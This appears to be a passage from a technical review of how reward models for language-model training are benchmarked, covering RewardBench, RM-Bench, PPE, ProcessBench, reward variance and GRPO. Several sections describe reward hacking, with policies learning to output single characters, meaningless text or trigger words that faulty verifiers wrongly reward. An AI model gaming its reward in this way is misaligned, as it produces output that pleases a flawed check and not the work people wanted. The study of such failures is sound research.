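One argument for benchmark accuracy is that it isolates the reward model, because every reward model scores the same fixed set of responses. A policy's score depends on much else. If a training run goes badly, the cause may be the reward model, the learning rate, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or the starting model itself. Malik and colleagues had to try several settings and report the best checkpoint for each reward model. Best-of-N removes the training algorithm as a factor, but not the policy. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *ProcessBench*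 that its reliability "can be heavily affected by the underlying solution generation model". Malik and colleagues used a weaker policy for their own best-of-16 tests because stronger policies got so many of the 16 answers right that even a poor reward model would usually pick a good one.

Policy scores based on final answers also miss bad reasoning, especially on hard problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

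A benchmark with separate sections can show where a reward model fails. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in Malik and colleagues' results, scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u". A developer can then collect more data on precise instructions, whereas a policy's average score would give little guidance about what to collect.

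Accuracy can also be defended on principle. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) says that when one answer is verifiably better, "a good reward model will choose the correct one 100% of the time". On this view, preferring a buggy program to a working one is a fault, whatever its effect on training. *RM-Bench*, *RMB*, *PPE* and *RewardBench 2* also report that their scores correlate with results in at least some uses, although *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues) calls accuracy a "prerequisite" for successful training and not a guarantee of it.

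### Tests of whole responses

RewardBench set the format for later benchmarks in 2024, with 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response, and a score based on pairwise accuracy. The prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. A further section of older preference data counts half as much as each of the others. The best model in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall. Several models reached 98% or more on ordinary chat, so that section could already barely distinguish between good reward models.

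In many such pairs, a strong language model wrote the preferred response and a weak one wrote the rejected response. A reward model could then pick the preferred response by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore used GPT-4o for nearly all the responses on both sides and made the rejected ones subtly wrong. In one example, two explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word, with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition". One reward model gave the correct version 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

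RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every preferred version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is measured on the three where the preferred response has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy on the three where the styles match, and hard accuracy on the three where the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

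This breakdown can change how a score is interpreted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, reproduces figures in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B averages 74.4 and Nemotron-340B-Reward, more than 500 times larger, averages 69.5. But on hard accuracy the small model scores 54.8 and the large one 56.1, so the small model's higher average comes entirely from comparisons in which style helps or makes no difference.

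RMB covers 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with prompts mostly from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Fourteen language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 scored them on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues turned these scores into more than 18,000 pairs, and also into lists that each contain one winner and at least two worse responses. On a list, a reward model earns credit only if it ranks the winner above every loser:

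$$\text{Best-of-N accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} g(w_i, l_{ij}).$$

Here $M$ is the number of lists, $P_i$ is the number of losers in list $i$, and $g$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the winner $w_i$ to the loser $l_{ij}$ and 0 otherwise. A single wrong comparison makes the product zero. Despite its name, this format uses stored responses, so it doesn't measure how well a reward model selects among answers from a particular developer's policy.

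PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. Besides pairwise accuracy, Frick and colleagues measure whether a reward model ranks the 20 language models involved as people do, and whether it is overconfident. The second part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one language model. Frick and colleagues plot how often the response the reward model scores highest is correct as the number of responses to choose from rises from 1 to 32. If the curve rises and then falls, the reward model is overrating wrong answers, which is a sign of overoptimization.

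RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. The overall score is the plain average of six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Questions in the ties domain have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Suppose it gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.4 and "brown" 4.1. The order is acceptable, but the model separates red from green by 0.6 and green from brown by only 0.3. Training a policy on these scores would reward a switch from green to red more than a switch from brown to green.

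### What random guessing would score

A reward model that assigned scores at random would rank the good response first 50% of the time against one bad response and 25% of the time against three. A fair comparison between the two formats has to account for this. A score of 70% on pairs and a score of 55% on groups of four are both 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The larger group also makes the task harder for a reward model that isn't guessing. One reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 85.9 on RewardBench and 68.0 on RewardBench 2. If a model ranks the good response above each bad one 85.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it ranks the good response above all three only 63% of the time. In practice errors cluster, because a good response that the model underrates may score below several bad ones at once, so the true figure would lie between 63% and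 86%. Malik and colleagues present the roughly 20-point average drop between the two benchmarks as evidence that RewardBench 2 is more challenging. It is, but the format alone could account for much of the drop.

Chance accuracy on RMB's lists depends on their length and on how the model judges. When a list has one winning response and two losing ones, random scores would rank the winner first a third of the time. A language model that guesses between two responses at a time would succeed only a quarter of the time, because it has to guess correctly in both comparisons.

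### Tests of reasoning steps

ProcessBench contains 3,400 mathematics solutions written by 12 language models. The task is to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues stop at the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution wrongly finds that x is 2, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not lead to the correct answer.

The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on fully correct solutions:

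$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones. It stays close to the lower of the two, and a model that approved every solution would score zero. In results listed by *GPRM* (2026), which proposes a new process reward model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct recognized 90.5% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 28.2% of the faulty ones. Its F1 is 43, while an ordinary average would be 59.

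Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, test for nine types of fault, including redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions and missing conditions. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, the dataset of human-labelled reasoning steps, and had GPT-4o insert faults. The result is 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with the same metric, gives the formula:

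$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{cor}}.$$

F1 has a different meaning here. $F1_{\text{err}}$ combines the share of wrong steps that the model flags with the share of its flags that are right, and $F1_{\text{cor}}$ does the same for correct steps. The separate scores matter because wrong steps are rare. A PRMBench solution has 13.4 steps on average, of which 2.1 are wrong, so a model that approved everything would be right on about 84% of steps. ReasonEval-7B nearly does this, approving 95.5% of correct steps and flagging 21.2% of wrong ones. It is also right on about 84% of steps, but its PRMScore is only 60.

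A score of 50 is far above chance on ProcessBench but at or near chance on PRMBench. On ProcessBench, a random choice among eight steps and "no error" would be right one time in nine. On PRMBench, coin flips would score about 43 by the formula, although Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50.

PRMBench results can also depend on the cut-off score below which a step counts as wrong. Song and colleagues give Skywork-PRM-7B a PRMScore of 65.1 in their main results and 36.2 in a later analysis, where the model rejects most correct steps. A stricter cut-off could produce that gap. Results on a fixed test set are therefore repeatable only if researchers also fix the cut-off.

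### Current scores

The 2026 figures below for RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which presents a way of using general language models as judges. The RMB figure, which covers only safety and code, comes from *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models. The ProcessBench figure comes from *GPRM*. The PRMBench figure comes from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) and is for a retrained version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

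| Benchmark | Random guessing | Best score in the original paper | High score in a 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 50 | 70.1 | 92.8 |
| RMB, best-of-N format | 33 or less | 70.5 (helpfulness), 68.2 (harmlessness) | 65.4 (safety and code) |
| RewardBench 2 | about 25 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| ProcessBench | about 11 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| PRMBench | about 43 | 68.8 | 67.3 |

RM-Bench is close to saturation, at least on its average score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reached 92.8, and Skill-RM with a 27-billion-parameter language model reached 91.5.

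RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement, mostly in precise instructions, mathematics and ties, since the Skywork model already scores above 96% on safety and focus. Skill-RM leads the Skywork model by 0.9 points, which is too small to mean much because each domain has only 102 to 495 prompts and the standard error of an overall score near 84 is about one point.

General reasoning models are near the ceiling on ProcessBench. Researchers still list o1-mini, which scored 87.9, as a reference point, though it dates from 2024 and later models are far stronger. Trained process reward models score lower. The strongest in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) was still Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from early 2025.

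PRMBench looks much less saturated, since people score 83.8. But its published results come mostly from small process reward models and general models of 2024 and early 2025. On MedPRMBench, GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 and a released medical process reward model scored 56.1, so current general models might do considerably better on PRMBench too. The RMB figures also come mostly from small models. On PPE's correctness pairs, the best reward model in the 2024 paper got 69% right, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still tests on PPE.

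### Label noise, style bias and reused prompts

One objection to accuracy is that the labels may be wrong. According to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on older preference datasets to 60–70%. RewardBench reduced this problem by including pairs in which one response has a checkable error, such as a bug or a false statement.

RewardBench 2 filters more heavily. For factuality, Malik and colleagues kept an example only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the label, which removed about 30%. They checked every mathematics example by hand and left out kinds of safety prompts on which developers disagree. ProcessBench used up to five experts per solution and kept a solution only if three agreed on the first error, which also removed about 30% of its examples.

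Filtering out disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable but the test less representative. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include those to the most challenging problems. A reward model used to train a policy will still have to score such responses, and high accuracy on clear cases is weak evidence that it will score them correctly.

PPE keeps the disagreement among its voters and relies on their number, 6,120 people. This makes the measured accuracy precise, but disagreement still limits how high it can go. RMB relies on GPT-4's judgment, which matched human annotators on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. On comparable helpfulness pairs from RewardBench, the annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 74.8% of the time overall, so GPT-4's helpfulness labels are not clearly worse. Still, a reward model that shares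 GPT-4's preferences has an advantage on RMB that it may not have with users.

Style bias is a more serious objection because the policy can learn it from the reward model. If longer answers score higher, the policy learns to write longer answers. RM-Bench showed that the bias was common. A leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6%, worse than guessing, on the benchmark's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Newer models do better, but they are still less accurate on hard comparisons than on easy ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 91.9% on easy comparisons and 70.1% on hard ones.

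The debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* raised one reward model's hard accuracy from 42.4 to 52.6 but lowered its easy accuracy from 87.6 to 82.0. The average rose by less than two points, so a developer looking only at the average would have missed most of the change.

PPE limits style cues in its correctness set by taking all 32 responses to a prompt from the same language model. NaiveVerbosityModel, a dummy scorer, got 46% of the correctness pairs right, which suggests that length alone doesn't help there. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built from. RewardBench 2 therefore draws its responses from 20 models, so that no single family has a large advantage.

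The remaining objection is that some reward model benchmarks reuse prompts from tests of policies. RewardBench and RM-Bench both took chat prompts from AlpacaEval, and PPE's correctness set comes entirely from such tests. Scores on a reward model benchmark and a policy test may agree partly because the two share prompts, and that agreement may not extend to new prompts. Training data can also overlap with a benchmark. PRMBench is based on PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison.

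About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions from WildChat users, and Malik and colleagues checked the benchmark for overlap with 20 common policy tests. These steps guard against contamination, but the protection weakens once the prompts are public, because anyone can then train on them. PPE's human preference set can be protected for longer, because Frick and colleagues can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena whenever the old ones leak into training data.

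## The case for judging a reward model by the policy it produces

Correct labels and unseen prompts would make a reward model's measured accuracy more reliable, but accuracy would still leave out things that affect training. It depends only on which of two responses the model scores higher, while many training algorithms also respond to how much higher. Researchers measure accuracy on stored responses, which may differ from those the policy will write. Accuracy also weights all errors equally, while a policy learns to repeat the errors that earn high scores. On this view, developers can't know how good a reward model is until they have trained a policy with it.

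### How score differences drive training

A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible output and converts the logits into probabilities. Real models do this one token at a time, but the arithmetic is simpler if each whole response has its own logit, $z_y$. Training to raise the expected reward then changes that logit in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big),$$

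where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. The logit of a response rises if the response scores above average, and it rises faster the further above average the score is.

Suppose a policy can write three responses, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, and starts out equally likely to write each. Two reward models score them.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Variance of the scores | Push on A's logit |
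|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0033 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.211 |

The first model's average score is 0.50, so the push on A is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.51 - 0.50) \approx 0.0033$. The second model's average is about 0.367, so the push is $\tfrac{1}{3}(1.0 - 0.367) \approx 0.211$, about 63 times as large. The second model ranks B and C in the wrong order, but this does little harm because the policy soon produces A nearly every time.

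Small differences in reward can also limit how far training can change the policy. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under the first reward model writes A only 40% of the time, however long training lasts, while the best policy under the second writes A almost always.

### The reward variance theorem

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this result. They measure how far a reward model separates a policy's responses by the reward variance,

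$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big],$$

and write $\bar V$ for its average over the training prompts at the start of training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is then at least

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\bar V^{1/3}},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the increase, the weight of the drift penalty, the maximum length of a response, and how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one, because a policy that has barely changed can't have improved much by any standard.

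The proof starts from an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient could still grow quickly and allow fast training, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small. The gradient therefore stays small for some time, and the parameters hardly move.

In the example, the first reward model has about 3,000 times less variance than the second, but because of the cube root its minimum training time is only about 14 times longer. The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. It also assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

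A second theorem directly addresses accuracy, for simplified policies with a separate logit for each response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The accurate model ranks all responses correctly but scores them within a tiny range, while the inaccurate one gives a single good response a high score and ranks the others in the wrong order. With $n$ possible responses, the inaccurate model's accuracy is at most $2/n$, which is two thirds for three responses, as in the example, and 0.2% for a thousand.

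This theorem shows that such reward models exist, but not that developers are likely to encounter them. Razin and colleagues note that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. They still consider accuracy desirable because it usually makes reward hacking less likely.

They also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent response a score of 1 and every other response −1. The reward variance is 0.64 for a policy that writes the excellent response 20% of the time, but about 0.000004 for one that writes it once in a million attempts, so the second policy learns almost nothing.

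None of this applies to best-of-N, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Razin and colleagues' experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward, because they needed one they could compute. They trained five new reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. This preserved the order of the responses to each prompt, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. They then used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with other samples for the same prompt.

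The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than models that ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. This is not surprising, because Razin and colleagues designed the accurate model to give almost no signal on half the prompts. Better evidence is that, in the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM, which supplied the true reward.

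The way the scores were scaled helps explain this. Before training, Razin and colleagues scaled each reward model's scores to a total variance of 1 across all prompts and responses. For ArmoRM, only about 0.26 of this was variance among responses to the same prompt, compared with 0.63 for the trained model with the highest reward variance. The rest was variance between prompts, which can't help a policy choose between two responses to the same prompt.

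The imperfect models lost their lead with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. The correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83 in the main experiment but only 0.26 to 0.41 in three variants with a smaller policy. In all four cases, averaging variance with accuracy predicted this gain better than variance alone did, which suggests that developers should measure both.

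### Algorithms that divide by the spread

An obvious objection is that low variance may be only a matter of scale, which a developer can fix by multiplying the scores. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, does something similar automatically. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}.$$

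If a group contains one each of A, B and C, GRPO gives A an advantage of 1.22 under the first reward model and 1.41 under the second, so the 63-fold difference shrinks to 15%. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the same effect in language-model agents. When every attempt in a group failed, only a small additional reward distinguished them, and changing its weight over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the training signal.

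This weakens Razin and colleagues' most striking demonstration. GRPO would almost exactly undo the division by 1,000, so their low-variance model should train a policy about as well as ArmoRM does. Their GRPO runs compared four public reward models and didn't include the low-variance one. They sampled two responses per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the score difference. Under standard GRPO, the size of that difference would then have had no effect on the reward signal.

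The results are consistent with this. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest reward variance of the four reward models for all three policies. It produced the largest gain in true reward for one policy and the second-largest for another. For the third, its gain was too close to the others to distinguish. Policies trained with higher-variance reward models did usually gain more on those models' own scores, but this is partly because the same change in a policy produces a bigger rise on a more spread-out scale.

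*MMR1* (2025) argues that the link between variance and progress still holds under GRPO, with different constants. But GRPO gives roughly the same variance to every group whose rewards differ at all, so the main remaining difference is between those groups and groups whose rewards are all the same.

Rescaling can't help if the reward model gives every response in a group the same score. The advantages are then all zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group, even if some responses are much better than others.

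Rescaling can make matters worse when the scores are nearly the same, because it amplifies noise. Suppose each score in the example also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. That error makes up about 60% of the variance in the first model's scores, so rescaling them mostly amplifies noise. It makes up only 0.05% of the variance in the second model's scores.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested this by removing the division from GRPO while training with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing the division made little difference in mathematics, with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a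 more extreme case, in which GRPO magnified negligible differences between scores until training failed. Subtracting the average without dividing solved the problem.

This kind of noise also lowers accuracy if researchers measure it on the same responses. With an error of 0.01, the first model would order about 81% of the three pairs correctly on average, instead of 100%. A benchmark whose pairs differ more obviously could fail to reveal the problem.

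The drift penalty also matters, because GRPO does not divide it by the spread. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts into six groups by reward variance. The reward's contribution to the update grew with the variance, while the contribution from the drift penalty and a term encouraging varied output stayed about the same. On low-variance prompts, the penalty and this term dominated. Updating only on prompts with high reward variance improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

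Removing the division also has a drawback. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning safe trajectories, warns that if a developer drops the division without adjusting the penalty, the penalty may prevent the policy from improving.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

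*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that check science answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. Most were "probes", small classifiers that use a language model's internal state to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. GPT-4o supplied their training labels. The alternative was a generative judge, which writes its verdict.

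Xie and colleagues scored the judges on a fixed set of answers, then used the judges as reward models to train the same four-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. GPT-4o graded the trained policies on 100 new questions. Xie and colleagues also examined eight groups of four responses from each policy to see how the judges behaved in training.

| Judge | Score on fixed answers | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 | Trained policy's score |
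|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, and training with any of the three judges improved it. But the 8B probe, the most accurate on fixed answers, trained the worst policy. It gave almost every response in the sampled groups close to the maximum reward, so GRPO had little difference in reward to learn from. The generative judge was the least accurate on fixed answers, but its scores varied the most and it trained a better policy than the 8B probe. Variation alone did not explain the ranking either, since the 1.7B probe's scores varied less than the generative judge's but it trained the best policy.

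Xie and colleagues offer the lack of variation only as a possible explanation, and eight groups per judge is a small sample. They also took the groups after 800 training steps, from a different policy for each judge. By then, the 8B probe's policy may have learned to write whatever that probe scored highly, in which case the uniform scores would be a result of reward hacking, not the original cause of the poor policy. In one example, the policy repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave the response a zero.

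The comparison has other limits. Xie and colleagues trained the probes used for rewards separately from those scored on fixed answers, and on fewer labels. The 95% confidence intervals for the two probes' policies overlap slightly (0.573–0.708 and 0.432–0.575) and don't account for variation between training runs. The study is a clear example of a benchmark ranking the wrong probe higher, but it doesn't establish how often low variance causes this error.

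### Stored responses and the policy's own responses

The 8B probe may have been accurate on stored answers and much less accurate on the answers its policy learned to write. Razin and colleagues measured this difference in accuracy for the reward models they trained.

| Training pairs taken from the policy | Accuracy on stored responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% |
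| Half | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A benchmark of stored responses would favour the reward model trained without any of the policy's own responses, even though that model was the least accurate on those responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

For process reward models, Zheng and colleagues recommend testing on the policy's own solutions. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with reward models that score whole responses and found no consistent benefit. Accuracy on the policy's own responses predicted the results of PPO training slightly better than accuracy on RewardBench's original responses did, but it predicted the results of best-of-N somewhat worse. However, their reward models differed only in how many training labels the researchers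 had randomly flipped. These random errors probably reduce accuracy on all responses, so the experiment may understate the difference between reward models trained on different data.

### Rare errors that a policy can exploit

Accuracy is an average over many comparisons, so a rare error hardly affects it. Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's responses contains a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards, scoring those responses 1 and all others close to 0. Only about 0.2% of random pairs would include a flawed response, so the flaw could lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the policy that maximizes this reward minus a drift penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$ would write flawed responses about 96% of the time.

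Whether a policy learns to exploit an error depends on whether it comes across the error during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that the policy's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the word "python" triggered a false approval, but levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". The policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. Counting mistakes on a benchmark would not show which of these errors harm the policy.

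*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a learned verifier for mathematics that did well on a fixed test but failed when used to train a policy. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgments. The policy had learned to produce responses that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single character (an opening brace, for example) or long stretches of meaningless text. Few benchmarks would include such responses, because policies rarely produce them until a reward model reinforces them.

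Higher accuracy can still reduce this kind of exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76–82% of the time, with a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended, although the panel continued to reject some of the verifier's judgments that it had met a criterion.

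## Experiments on whether benchmark accuracy predicts results in use

To test whether benchmark accuracy predicts results in use, researchers score several reward models on a benchmark, then use each one to train a policy or select a policy's answers. They judge the resulting answers by a separate standard and calculate how well the benchmark scores correlate with those judgments. Published correlations range from about −0.4 to 0.87. Much of this variation comes from which reward models the researchers compared and whether they used them for selection or training.

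### Policy regret

Wen and colleagues ask how much a policy loses because its reward model is imperfect, a loss they call policy regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy's answers, and let $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within a fixed distance of the starting model. Then

$$\text{Regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}.$$

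If the possible averages run from −1.0 to 3.0 and a policy reaches 2.0, its regret is 0.25.

Like Razin and colleagues, Wen and colleagues used a reward model in place of the true reward. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gives 90 pairs. They then used each reward model to improve the same Llama policy, once with best-of-N and once with PPO, on the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench.

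The best possible policy is also unknown, so they replaced regret with a ratio they could compute. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy improved with the imperfect reward model and $\pi^*$ the one improved with the true reward, the ratio is

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

If a policy starts at 1.0 and reaches 2.5, but would have reached 3.0 if trained on the true reward, it achieves 75% of the possible gain. Wen and colleagues call this percentage a measure of regret, although a higher value means less regret.

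Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also checked where the most accurate reward model's policy ranked among all nine and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks, which gave 0.52 for PPO. Always ranking second would give 0.50, and picking at random would give about 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is much better than guessing, but it often misses the best reward model.

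Part of the problem could be how benchmarks measure accuracy. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results better when the test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, and PPO results better when they compared a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model judges mostly good responses. On this evidence, a benchmark for training should contain many pairs in which both responses are good.

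Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error barely predicted results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This casts doubt on the proposal by Zheng and colleagues to make calibration a primary metric, although it was meant for process reward models.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. On average, the share of any increase in the learned reward that is real is

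$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

They write accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d},$$

where $\pi$ is the number, not the policy. At 75% accuracy half of the increase is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths is. Two equally accurate reward models would then be equally useful. The best-of-N results included clear exceptions to this curve, so the errors were not all of this kind, even though the reward models differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped.

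### Selecting answers

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of best-of-N. Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. It generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding, factual recall and chat. Each of 113 reward models selected the response it rated highest, and Malik and colleagues scored the selected responses. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated with the average quality of the responses they selected (Pearson correlation 0.87, calculated from the scores themselves instead of their ranks).

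Among the benchmark's sections, factuality had the strongest link with the overall results, and mathematics was especially informative about mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues found a similar match between subjects with best-of-N, where accuracy on coding pairs had a correlation of 0.72 with results on coding prompts. The match did not hold reliably under PPO. For mathematics, the correlation fell from 0.61 under best-of-N to 0.15 under PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers others.

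These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, found rank correlations of −0.4 to 0.4 between scores on benchmarks like RewardBench and best-of-N results. But Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 with RewardBench's own prompts and responses.

Data from Malik and colleagues suggest an explanation. They list both RewardBench scores and best-of-N results for 17 of their reward models, and the correlation calculated from these figures is 0.95. But they had deliberately spoiled three of the 17 by flipping labels in the training data. Without those three, the correlation falls to 0.43. The spoiled models scored between 22 and 68 on RewardBench and the others between 76 and 89, so the benchmark easily separated broken reward models from working ones but was much less reliable at ranking the working ones. If Zhou and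 colleagues compared mostly competent reward models, their low figures are compatible with the high ones.

### Training policies and asking people

Frick and colleagues tested their PPE benchmark by training policies and asking the public to judge them. They chose nine reward models, mostly recent ones with high RewardBench scores. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the response it scored highest on each prompt with another of the 16 drawn at random, and trained a copy of the policy on those pairs with DPO. They then put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

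| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |
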